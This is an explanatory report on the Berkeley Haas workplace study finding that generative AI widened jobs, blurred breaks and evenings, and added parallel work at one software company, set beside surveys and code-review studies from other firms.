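# How generative AI widened jobs and increased workloads in the Berkeley Haas workplace study

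## The company, the method and the main terms

The Berkeley Haas workplace study examined how generative AI changed daily work at one US technology company. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to written requests, called prompts. Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there, followed the company's staff for eight months in 2025. They reported that the software did not lighten work there, contrary to many people's expectations: employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

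Their article appeared in Harvard Business Review, a management magazine, in February 2026. In a blog post with the same title, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Willison (2026) described the article's contents as initial findings.

Ranganathan studies work, in particular how it relates to identity and inequality and how technology changes it. Her ExpertFile profile lists a doctorate from MIT's Sloan School of Management, posts at Stanford from 2015 to 2021, and Haas since then. VoxDev's *Aruna Ranganathan*, a profile from her Stanford years, describes research that combined field experiments and statistics with ethnography and interviews, mainly on people in low-income occupations in developing countries. In a field experiment, researchers change something for one group and leave a similar group alone. In ethnography, they observe people in their own setting over a long period,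 and usually interview them too. The Haas project uses only ethnography and interviews, and most of its strengths and limits follow from that choice.

In an interview for the university, Ye told Laura Counts that the pair began with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. They wanted to understand how the tools were shaping everyday practice. During the fieldwork, they noticed a pattern in how hard people were working that did not fit the usual story about AI saving time. Starting without a hypothesis gave them less reason to look only for signs of overwork, but a pattern suggested by one set of observations still needs to be tested on another.

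### Eight months of observation

The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports two days a week on site, which would come to roughly seventy days over eight months. Ye watched how people arranged their days and moved between tasks, and which tools they used. Ye also sat in on meetings and joined everyday conversations to hear how staff talked about AI and where they disagreed about it. The researchers also followed internal communications, according to Moth's *A Study Watched 200 Workers Use AI for Eight Months*, a post on a site for software developers.

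Ye then conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of topics but can ask about whatever the answers raise. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye asked them to go through their workflows step by step and say what had changed since AI arrived: what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, where their time went, and how they felt at the end of the day.

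Some press accounts are unclear about how many people the study followed. ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* reports that the researchers followed the habits of 200 workers, but the company employs roughly 200 people in total. If each interview was with a different person, the interviews covered about a fifth of the staff. Ye probably saw more people than that at work, but two days a week is not enough to follow 200 people closely.

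The company offered all staff company-paid subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace* infers from mentions of code and Slack, a workplace messaging service, that these were office workers and software engineers, quite possibly using tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Some employees ran several AI agents at once. These are generative AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so a user can start one and then do something else.

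The company did not require employees to use AI, which rules out the simplest explanation for the extra work, that managers ordered people to use AI and then gave them more to do. People can still feel pressure from a colleague's output, a deadline or worry about their jobs, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the researchers found an implicit pressure once employees saw one another doing more. "Voluntary" here describes the company's policy on AI, not how free people felt to ignore the tools.

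### Effort per hour and hours worked

Ranganathan and Ye use "work intensification" to cover a faster pace, a wider range of tasks and work in more hours of the day. Ye described three forms of it to Counts: people took on tasks that had belonged to others, worked during what used to be pauses, and kept several pieces of work going at once.

The term therefore covers two quantities that can move independently. One is the number of hours a person works. The other is how much effort goes into each of those hours. Total effort is the product of the two:

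total effort = hours worked × average effort per hour

Economists who write about work often use "intensity" to mean effort per hour and treat longer hours separately. The authors use the term more broadly, so finding no increase in hours would not by itself refute them.

A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Someone who is at a desk from nine to five and takes an hour of breaks works for seven hours.

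- If this person fills half the break time with prompts, working time rises to seven and a half hours, while the day still starts at nine and ends at five.
- If the breaks stay as they were but the person sends one prompt at nine in the evening, the workday span, meaning the time between the first and last recorded activity of the day, jumps from eight hours to twelve. The work itself has grown by a few minutes.
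- If the person keeps the same seven hours but now writes a document while checking the output of two AI agents, neither the hours nor the span changes at all. Effort per hour has gone up.

A record of when people log on and off would miss the first and third of these changes and greatly exaggerate the second.

ActivTrak, a company that sells workplace productivity software, analyzed the computer activity of 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the workday span averaged 7.6 hours among employees who did not use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours among those who did. The heaviest users also switched between applications 15.2% more often per hour. The span measures how far the workday stretches, and switching roughly indicates how dense it is, but neither directly measures hours worked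 or effort. The comparison also can't establish that AI caused these differences, since people who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI.

Output is a third quantity, and it is easy to confuse with effort. If AI drafts a memo in ten minutes that used to take an hour, the employee produces more per hour but puts in no extra effort. So when Ranganathan and Ye write that employees worked "at a faster pace," they could be referring to quicker tools, harder work or both. Ye's description of a workday that becomes "denser and more cognitively demanding," and of people who felt busier and more stretched, suggests that harder work was a large part of it.

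On site, Ye could watch an employee type prompts over lunch or switch between three windows during a meeting, but could not see work done at ten in the evening. For evening work, the researchers had to rely on interviews and any traces it left in internal messages. The evidence for denser days is therefore more direct than the evidence for longer ones. Ye did not mention any timekeeping when describing the method to Counts.

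### What one company can show

Long observation is useful for showing how a change comes about. A researcher who returns week after week can see an employee try something out of curiosity, do it again, and later treat it as part of the job, and can see who has to deal with the result. A single survey would record only the last stage.

Combining observation with interviews can also reveal mixed feelings. Ye was most surprised that employees spoke of momentum and new ability when describing the moments in which they were using AI, while some sounded stretched and less able to switch off when describing their work as a whole. A questionnaire with a single question about satisfaction could easily have captured one of these moods and missed the other.

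A study of one firm can't show how common the pattern is. The company was small, in the technology sector and generous with AI tools, and many of its people wrote code or worked next to people who did. Gizmodo doubts that hospital receptionists or school administrators would welcome, or even recognize, a job in which they build their own software. In a study of similar design, *Beyond the Org Chart*, Rosenthal and Iqbal (2026) interviewed 24 people at another company that had embraced AI. They wanted to understand how work processes might be changing as professionals stretch the limits of their roles. If the same process appears at both companies, it is less likely to be peculiar to the first, though two companies enthusiastic about AI are still a poor guide to ordinary ones.

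Ranganathan also worked on *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The project is separate from the Haas fieldwork and belongs to the Work AI Institute, which is tied to Glean, a seller of workplace AI. Unlike an ethnography, a survey can estimate how widespread something is, and 87% of respondents in this one said they used AI at work. However, the answers are respondents' own estimates, and a report of hours saved may not show how those hours were used. Hinds and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample leans toward senior staff, heavier AI use and the technology sector.

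The study also can't establish the average size of the change. Forty interviewees may agree that they do more than they did, but calculating a percentage increase would require measurements from before and after.

The most serious gap in the Haas study is the lack of evidence about what would have happened without AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organization, acknowledges the same limit in its own work. It presents its findings as a description of what staff reported, and distinguishes them from a well-known study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which 5,172 customer-support agents received an AI assistant in stages. A staged rollout lets researchers compare agents who already have the tool with those still waiting for it in the same month, so a busy season or a new manager affects both groups. At the company in the Haas study,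 every employee had access to the subscriptions. Some used them less than others, but people who hold back from a tool probably differ from enthusiasts in other ways, including how much work they like to take on.

The interviews asked people to think back to what changed once AI arrived, so the researchers had to reconstruct part of the earlier situation from memory, which is a weak way to measure workload. A company of 200 can also change a lot in eight months for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a product launch, a departure that nobody replaces or worry about quarterly results. Ye could ask about such things and watch for them. An account of the steps by which AI led to a particular extra task is real evidence that AI played a part in that task, but much weaker evidence that the person's total workload would otherwise have stayed lower.

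Ranganathan and Ye call their research "in-progress." In *Study*, heise online treats the published results as interim, and Landymore describes the study as ongoing in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*. As of early December 2026, ten months after the magazine article, no full academic paper appears to have followed. Such a paper would normally explain how the researchers sorted their notes, how many interviewees reported each pattern and which cases did not fit it. Outsiders need those details to judge whether the account describes most of the company or mainly its most enthusiastic AI users.

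### Three views of the extra work

The authors attribute the extra work to what AI makes possible. Tasks become easier to start, doing more feels rewarding, and people widen their own jobs until everyone expects the higher output. If they are right, workloads should rise even where managers don't demand more, and workers should be slow to notice.

Others hold that AI lightens work or makes it better. They can point to the respondents of Hinds and colleagues, who estimated that automation saved them about 11 hours a week, and to ITPro's observation that staff at the company in the Haas study found their wider responsibilities empowering. If this view is right, the saved hours should show up as shorter days, rest or work that people prefer.

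The remaining view is that employers and markets are the cause. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, argue that AI lengthens the workday most where it greatly raises the output of an extra hour of work and makes workers easier to monitor. Competition strengthens the effect because workers with little bargaining power cannot keep the gains, which go to firms or consumers instead. A company that leaves AI use optional can still fit this account if its staff fear falling behind. But the account implies that two companies with the same tools should see different effects if employees at one are better able to say no.

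## How people took on work that had belonged to others

Task expansion means taking on work that used to belong to someone else, or that no one would have attempted. At the company in the Haas study, product managers, who decide what a product should do and what to build first, began writing code. Researchers and designers took on engineering tasks, according to Tech Brew (2026). Ye told Counts that people came to regard more work as "my job."

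### From a first attempt to a wider job

A product manager who wants a small change to a program normally has to ask an engineer, because the engineer knows the programming language and how the existing code fits together. Having to ask also filters requests, since the engineer can say the change isn't worth making or leave it until more important work is done.

Generative AI supplies some of the knowledge people lack for unfamiliar work, and ITPro attributes the wider range of tasks to employees using the tools this way. A product manager can describe a software change in plain English, get code back and ask what an error message means. The first version may be poor, but it takes minutes, and nobody else has to agree to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that people took on more work partly because AI made tasks easy to begin.

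AI doesn't ease every stage of a task equally, though. It makes a first draft of some code much easier to produce, but helps less with testing it in unusual cases, fitting it into a large program and repairing it six months later. This later work comes after the person has decided to start, so someone who judges a task by its first hour will take on more than someone who considers all the work involved. Ye did not describe measuring this, but it fits the account of how jobs widened.

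Much of the expansion began as "just trying things," according to the researchers' article, as quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. These attempts "accumulated into a meaningful widening of job scope." For example, a product manager might use AI to build a small tool for sorting customer complaints. If it works and two colleagues ask for extra features, the product manager could be maintaining software by the next quarter, even though no one decided that this was part of the job.

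Colleagues also had fewer chances to point out problems. Information Age reports that employees working outside their usual roles often took guidance from AI rather than from peers. An engineer might have mentioned that a similar tool already existed, or that a planned change would soon break the new one. An AI tool with access to the code can find the existing tool, but it can miss the planned change because engineers' plans often exist only in conversation.

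Employees "absorbed work that might previously have justified additional help or headcount," Ranganathan and Ye write in a line that Gizmodo quotes. ITPro counts this as a benefit to the company. The "might" matters because the published accounts don't identify any vacancy that the company dropped. Companies also put off hiring when money is tight, and staff then cover for missing colleagues with or without AI.

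### Why people welcomed the extra tasks

Employees found the wider jobs empowering, and Ye told Counts that the jobs often felt self-driven and even exciting at first. People who had been waiting for an engineer could now see their own idea working the same afternoon, and the researchers described projects that had been out of reach as "newly accessible." Some employers and researchers consider wider jobs a benefit in themselves.

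Interviews at other companies help explain the appeal. For *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build software products, including designers, product managers, engineers and founders. "Vibe coding" means making software by describing it to an AI, while reading and writing little of the code. The term spread after a 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Interviewees said that vibe coding sped up their experiments, helped them be creative and let more people take part. They also tended to base their sense of ownership more on deciding what to make than on producing the code, so a product manager can feel that a feature is entirely their own work without being able to explain how it runs.

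The interviewees also complained of unreliable code, trouble fitting it into existing systems and a false sense of productivity. Li and colleagues found that vibe coding could teach people something about programming, but only if they already had coding skills. Their participants were a favorable group, since all of them were required to have used an AI coding tool for professional work or a substantial side project. Even so, many used vibe coding mainly for personal projects and early prototypes. A prototype that nobody else depends on creates little work for colleagues until someone wants to add it to the real product.

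Li and colleagues use the term more loosely than Karpathy did. They describe four stages: planning, generating code, debugging it, and testing and reviewing it. People often go back a stage. The amount of work left for the engineer depends largely on how much debugging and testing a newcomer does before handing over the code.

### How common wider jobs are

Surveys suggest that this experience is widespread. OpenAI (2025) reported that 75% of the users it surveyed at client companies could do tasks they couldn't do before, and that coding-related messages from workers outside technical functions had grown by 36%. Atlassian (2026), which sells software for coordinating teams, surveyed 1,000 US knowledge workers in May and June 2026 and described the results as a broader follow-up to the Haas study. The heaviest AI users were nearly twice as likely to take on other teams' work and twice as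 likely to handle specialized tasks without consulting an expert. Information Age described a similar shift from asking colleagues for advice to asking AI.

Both companies sell AI products and relied on workers' self-reports. In Atlassian's survey, 92% of respondents said their responsibilities had outgrown their original job description over the past year. A share that high probably reflects a good deal of ordinary growth in people's jobs. Ambitious employees may also be quicker to adopt AI and to volunteer for more work.

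Records of what people did give smaller numbers. Manager.dev's *When non-devs open PRs* reports data from Linear, whose software product teams use to track their tasks. In June 2025, only 1–3% of product managers and designers had attached a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues check before accepting) to one of their own tasks. By June 2026 the share had reached 8–10%. These figures are minimums, because people can open pull requests without linking them to a task. Linear's *AI usage patterns in software teams* (2026) reports that the share of product staff active on Linear's AI features rose from 12% to 34% over the first half of 2026. Using AI is therefore much more common among them than submitting code. The company in the Haas study was early, since its product managers were already coding in 2025.

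An older and much broader survey did not clearly show this change. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI in their jobs. People who adopt AI may already be in jobs that are changing, so Henseke compared similar occupations across countries with different adoption rates. Higher adoption had no clearly detectable effect on whether workers said technology had removed tasks from their jobs or added new ones. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and Henseke suggests that workplaces were still beginning to fit AI into their work.

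Henseke also cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted it. In a field experiment that Henseke cites, an AI assistant for office software did not change the mix of tasks. The wide task expansion that Ye saw therefore seems to depend on capable tools, staff who can choose their own projects, and software as the product. Code suits this expansion especially well because a newcomer can run it and see at once whether it appears to work.

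### The work left for engineers

If a product manager writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written, the engineer should have less to do. Task expansion increases total work only if the person taking on the task is slower at it than the engineer, if nobody would have done it otherwise, or if the engineer still has to spend time on it. Ranganathan and Ye report that some tasks were new and that engineers spent considerable time on colleagues' projects.

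Engineers reviewed and corrected code that colleagues had made with AI, coached people who were vibe coding, and finished pull requests that colleagues had left incomplete. The coaching is easy to overlook because a company's records list who wrote and approved a change, but not the time someone spent explaining why it failed. Finishing another person's pull request can take longer than writing the code from scratch, since the engineer first has to work out what the existing code does.

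*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking such code can be tiring. The researchers used AI to label the contents of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit discussions by software developers, and built a theory of how AI affects code review. The theory starts from the premise that AI increases the amount of code but not the number of people able to check it. Reviewers can respond by skimming or by spending more of their week reviewing, which many enjoy less than programming. Either way, they may lose the motivation to review carefully.

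Two features of AI-written code make this worse, according to the developers whom Agarwal and colleagues studied. The code tends to look tidy and professional even when it's wrong, so reviewers check it less carefully. Often nobody can explain the design, because no person worked it out. A product manager can explain what a feature is for, but may not be able to tell an engineer why it stores the same data in two places. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. People who write online about code review are also more likely than most to have strong feelings about it.

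Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) measured a similar transfer of work in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They studied activity from July 2020 to July 2022 in open-source projects owned by Microsoft, to which outsiders can contribute code. GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, entered limited preview in June 2021 and officially supported only five programming languages. The researchers compared projects and contributors using those languages with others using languages Copilot did not yet support.

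After the launch, the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved changes to the code) and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom the study calls core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests needed 2.4% more rework after submission. Work shifted in the same direction as at the Haas company, with newcomers writing more and experts writing less and checking more.

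The sizes of these effects are uncertain, partly because Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot and had to infer it from programming languages. They also grouped people by how much they had contributed beforehand. Unusually busy contributors tend to slow down later and unusually quiet ones to pick up, whatever tools they have, so part of the contrast between the groups may be a return to normal. Copilot in 2021 mostly suggested the next few lines of code, whereas people can now ask an AI agent for a whole feature.

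### A company that set out to double its output

The closest quantitative counterpart to the Haas study is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It followed 802 developers at another software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI programming tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use.

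He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a "staggered" difference-in-differences design because people started at different times. Comparing developers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because early adopters had already been submitting far more pull requests than their coworkers.

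A made-up case shows the arithmetic. A developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, an increase of 30%. Over the same period, colleagues whose AI use stays the same go from 20 to 22, an increase of 10%. The method credits AI only with the difference between those growth rates, 1.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 18%. For the whole company, He and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

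log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β × AI use + unexplained variation

"AI use" equals one in months when the developer uses the tools and zero otherwise, so β is the average increase at adoption. The month term controls for holidays, deadlines and anything else that affects everyone at once. He and colleagues added each person's accumulated use in a fuller version, to see whether the gain grew with experience.

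The method assumes that adopters' output would have moved in parallel with their colleagues' if they had not started using AI. The two groups' output moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that some people decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI.

The table sets the early part of the record, before the target, beside its end.

| Measure | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
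|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines of code per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Active days per developer per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity in off-hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

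Output per developer slightly more than doubled, reaching the target in the tenth month. New recruits don't explain the rise, since the 246 developers active at both the start and the end increased their output by about the same factor. He and colleagues estimate, using their preferred method, that AI raised an adopter's output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came when people started, and the rest built up as they used the tools more. Stricter methods give smaller and less certain effects. The remaining growth came in early 2026, among users and non-users alike. It may partly reflect better models or automated reviewers that helped everyone, so He and colleagues put AI's overall contribution between a factor of 1.5 and the full 2.09.

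The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although part of this difference may exist because productive people find more uses for AI. The increase was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

The typical pull request grew longer, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence that developers did more work rather than merely gaming the count. They could not tell how useful the added code was, or whether some of the fixes repaired mistakes that AI had introduced.

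Adoption raised managers' output by about 86%, the largest proportional gain, compared with 27% for the most junior developers and about 40% for senior engineers. He and colleagues interpret this as managers who had submitted little code contributing more of it. This is the closest their results come to task expansion, since people whose main job was to direct others went back to writing code. However, the comparison included only 42 managers, and an 86% increase from a low starting point may amount to few pull requests. Engineering managers also often know how to program already, so AI may have given them back the time to do it, whereas a product manager who wrote code at the Haas company was doing something new. He and colleagues give no separate figures for product managers or designers.

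Longer working time explains little of the increase in pull requests. Developers were active on about one more day a month, while pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. The researchers attribute at most a fifth of the total gain to the extra days. Off-hours activity, which they define as anything more than five hours from a developer's usual weekday working time, rose by four percentage points. The workday span lengthened by about 40 minutes after adoption, and weekend work rose from 0.3 to 0.6 days a month.

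These measures probably overstate the change in hours, because every additional pull request leaves a time stamp even if it took two minutes. They also omit meetings, reading and any other work that the code records don't capture. Multitudes, a company that measures software teams, also found that across more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and code submissions outside normal hours by 19.6%, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Multitudes did not establish that AI caused either change.

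### Who checked the extra code

Total pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied grew 3.1-fold, because there were more developers and each submitted more. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer therefore doubled:

3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.1

The number of pull requests each reviewer read carefully grew much less than the number they reviewed. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so humans reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89). Divided among 1.5 times as many reviewers, that's an increase of roughly 60% each. The same calculation for pull requests with a written human comment gives an increase of only about 10% per reviewer. Direct counts by He and colleagues agree with this. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull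 requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

So reviewers met most of the extra demand by approving more without comment, and automated tools took over much of the rest. This spared people a lot of reading, but it also meant that the company was adding far more code while a smaller share of it got a considered human opinion. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, cites similar anecdotes from readers, in which some reviewers approve whatever the automated tool has not flagged, while those who still read closely feel overloaded. A few conscientious people may therefore carry most of the burden, which a company-wide average can hide.

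People waited longer for careful reviews. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. After allowing for size, author and month, He and colleagues found that pull requests the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers seem to have spent longer understanding them.

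In public open-source projects, by contrast, human review of AI agents' code became more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for code written by people. Volunteers who maintain a project may have become more wary of agents' work while the company was learning to rely on automated checks. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends depend on definitions. Agents' code can appear to get more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether researchers count the developer who started the agent as a reviewer or as the author.

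The evidence on rework is also mixed. If thinner review had let many more faulty changes through, the company should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-labeled code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers regard these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that they would miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. In a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research team, however, heavier AI use was associated with more releases that teams had to withdraw or patch, according to Scientific American.

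### How closely the two companies match

Both companies made software and paid for AI tools, and at both, experts spent more effort on other people's code. But one had announced a target of doubling its output, while the other did not require anyone to use AI. A study by He and colleagues found that the target had little immediate effect. Apart from the effect of adopting AI, output rose by about 10% in the months after the announcement. The main gains began when each developer started using the tools, and colleagues who faced the same target but did not use AI did not improve as much.

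This makes pressure alone an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out as a factor. The announcement set off the wave of adoption, and a developer with a target to meet has good reason to use a faster tool to produce more pull requests rather than to work a shorter day. Published accounts contain little about how much work managers expected at the company in the Haas study, so the comparison is between a known output target and an unknown level of ordinary demand.

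The company with the target also used automated review on most pull requests, so its engineers' reading grew much less than the amount of code. In the published descriptions of the Haas company, engineers do the checking, correcting and coaching themselves. At a company without automated reviewers, a similar rise in code could take more of employees' time or leave more changes waiting. Even good automated review would remove only part of the work that Ranganathan and Ye describe, because an engineer may still have to teach a product manager how to test a change, or take over a project that the product manager can't finish.

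The extra code also came from different people. Ranganathan and Ye attribute part of the burden to code from colleagues outside engineering, but at the company with the target, the developers themselves were producing about twice as much. He and colleagues' results therefore can't confirm that code from outside engineering adds much to the burden. Xu and colleagues' evidence comes closer, since the least active contributors increased their output while experts reviewed more, but it comes from volunteers on an open-source project, who work under different conditions from salaried product managers with deadlines. A company could check the claim by sorting its pull requests by the author's job and comparing how much time engineers spend reviewing, correcting and finishing each group's code.

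## How work entered breaks and evenings and ran in parallel

Besides task expansion, which changed whose work people did, Ranganathan and Ye describe two more changes. Boundaries blurred as work spread into breaks, evenings and other moments that used to be free of it, and people worked in parallel, keeping several tasks moving at once. Both changes happened because, with generative AI, one short message is enough to start a task or move it forward.

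Writing a report or fixing a program used to take a stretch of uninterrupted time, so a ten-minute gap was of little use. A person can write a prompt in ten minutes. The AI then keeps working, so the person can rest or start something else.

### Prompts at lunch and in the evening

Ye told Counts that employees sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, and in the evening when an idea came to them. Gizmodo adds that they also did so during meetings and while waiting for things to load. Prompting at lunch or in the evening takes up time off, but a meeting is already work, and few people would call waiting for a file to load a break.

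Some people got into the habit of sending one last prompt before lunch or after hours, according to Tech Brew. *Feeling Burned Out at Work?* (Rumage, 2026) explains that they did this so the AI could work while they were away. When a twenty-second message can produce a draft by one o'clock, going to lunch without sending it starts to feel wasteful. But somebody then has to read the draft, so sending the message also commits the person to a task straight after lunch, and may bring them back to their desk early.

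Ranganathan and Ye write that this prompting "rarely felt like doing more work." Rumage attributes that partly to the chatbots' conversational style, which made tasks seem less formal. Hardly anyone would record a thirty-second prompt at lunch as overtime.

The speed of the reply probably matters too. An email to a colleague takes no longer to write than a prompt, but the colleague may not answer until the afternoon. A chatbot usually answers within a minute, and its answer often needs a correction or raises another question, so one message sent over lunch can easily turn into six.

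People also carry this habit into the evening on their phones. Sharon Gai, who wrote a book on doing more with AI, told Rumage that people were prompting at nine or ten at night and had the tool with them wherever they went. Gai had also asked a conference audience whether they worked more or less since adopting AI, and almost everyone said more. These answers are weak evidence about working time, which records of hours measure better, but they suggest that the experience is familiar outside the company in the Haas study.

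### Why people noticed late

Ranganathan and Ye report that some workers got into the habit of prompting AI during breaks and realized only later that the breaks no longer restored them as they had before.

Workers probably took so long to notice because a single prompt at lunch requires almost no effort and helps immediately. Any harm comes from repetition. By the time someone feels it, prompting has become a normal part of lunch, and they have no recent lunch without it for comparison. People also tended to enjoy prompting, which gave them little reason to suspect it of doing harm.

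Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people need breaks to recharge and work effectively. People who give up breaks also lose time with colleagues, which Silverstein considers as important to working life as the work itself. This is a clinician's general opinion, since Silverstein did not observe the company. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people wait for AI agents, cites earlier research that supports Silverstein's point about recharging. In that research, short breaks supported well-being and sustained attention. A person who spends a break wondering whether the AI has finished gets less of that benefit, because part of their attention is still on the task.

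However, the workers' recollections can't establish that losing breaks caused their tiredness. The same workers were also working faster, on a wider range of tasks, and switching between them more often, any of which could leave someone tired after lunch. Comparing the same person's days with and without lunchtime prompts would help separate the causes, but the published accounts describe no such comparison.

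Ranganathan and Ye write that the boundary between work and the rest of life "did not disappear, but it became easier to cross." People still went to lunch and went home, but doing a bit of work there took less effort, and tasks felt less finished for the day. Ye told Counts that the workday had lost some of its natural stopping points. A stopping point might be a problem that needs a fresh mind or a colleague who has left for the day, but in either case a worker can still ask an AI to try.

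### How waiting became parallel work

Developers at the company wrote code by hand while an AI produced an alternative version. According to a passage of the article that Willison quotes, some people ran several agents at once, and others revived long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background. Ye also described employees leaving AI processes running while they reviewed code, drafted documents or attended meetings.

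These habits all add work. A developer who asks for an alternative version has two solutions to compare instead of one to finish. Each additional agent produces another result to check. Revived tasks had been left undone for lack of time, sometimes because they were never worth much. They may take little effort to restart, but somebody still has to decide whether the results are good enough to use.

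Much of this starts while people wait for an agent, which often needs a few minutes to finish a job. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used such tools several times a day, about what they did in the meantime. The waits were hard to plan around because the same kind of request might take seconds or an hour. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Those who switched away found their attention somewhere between rest and work, so a wait that looks like a pause on a timesheet can still give the person no rest.

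Pu and colleagues then watched 16 people use agents to make short videos or simple web tools. The median wait for the agent was a little over a minute. With the ordinary software, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits. One spent a wait answering a manager's questions. Another listed email and work messages among the things they did while waiting, but also texting a partner and shopping for a gift. People can therefore use the same waits for personal matters during working time, a possibility the published accounts of the Haas study barely mention.

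For part of the session, participants also had a side panel called Sidecar, which kept them on one subject by letting them think through the same task while the agent ran. With it, they left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and felt less scattered, but reported a higher mental workload.

A made-up example shows how quickly waiting time can fill up. Suppose each task takes two minutes to explain to an agent, eight minutes for the agent to carry out and three minutes to check. With one agent, the person is busy for five minutes in every thirteen. A second agent raises that to ten. A third would need fifteen minutes of attention in every thirteen, so finished work starts to pile up. The number of agents that one person can keep going is:

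(attention per task + running time per task) ÷ attention per task = 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6

If remembering where each task stood takes another minute, the attention needed rises to six minutes and the limit falls to 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3. The person now spends more than twice as much of the working day concentrating, even though the day hasn't become longer.

### The "partner" and its price

Ranganathan and Ye write that employees took on parallel work partly because they felt they had a "partner" that could help them get through their workload. The feeling has some basis, since a person can now hand over the first attempt at a dull or difficult task and see progress while doing something else.

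A human partner, though, can also take responsibility for the result. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) examined how far this applies to AI in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. They analyzed articles and other records by four early adopters of coding agents, including Willison, and then surveyed a wider group of developers in 2026. In 2025 the early adopters gave agents only supporting roles. By 2026 agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable for it. Ververs and colleagues call their research exploratory and don't claim it represents developers in general. If the same holds at the company in the Haas study, each task an employee hands to the "partner" comes back to that employee for a decision.

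Ranganathan and Ye write that working in parallel meant continually switching attention, frequently checking the AI's output and keeping a growing number of tasks open. Workers felt they were always juggling, even when the work felt productive. Sustained switching, checking and deciding can cause mental tiredness.

Switching between tasks takes time because people have to recall what they were doing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that earlier studies found it lowers productivity. Checking on the AI adds more switches. For *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three specialists in agents that operate a computer's screen. Twelve participants moved to other tasks while the AI worked on something long or complex, and some kept returning to see how it was doing. One checked constantly for fear of losing the flow of the original task,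 which protects that task but keeps interrupting the second one. People who stayed away longer often had to scroll through logs or old messages to work out what had happened.

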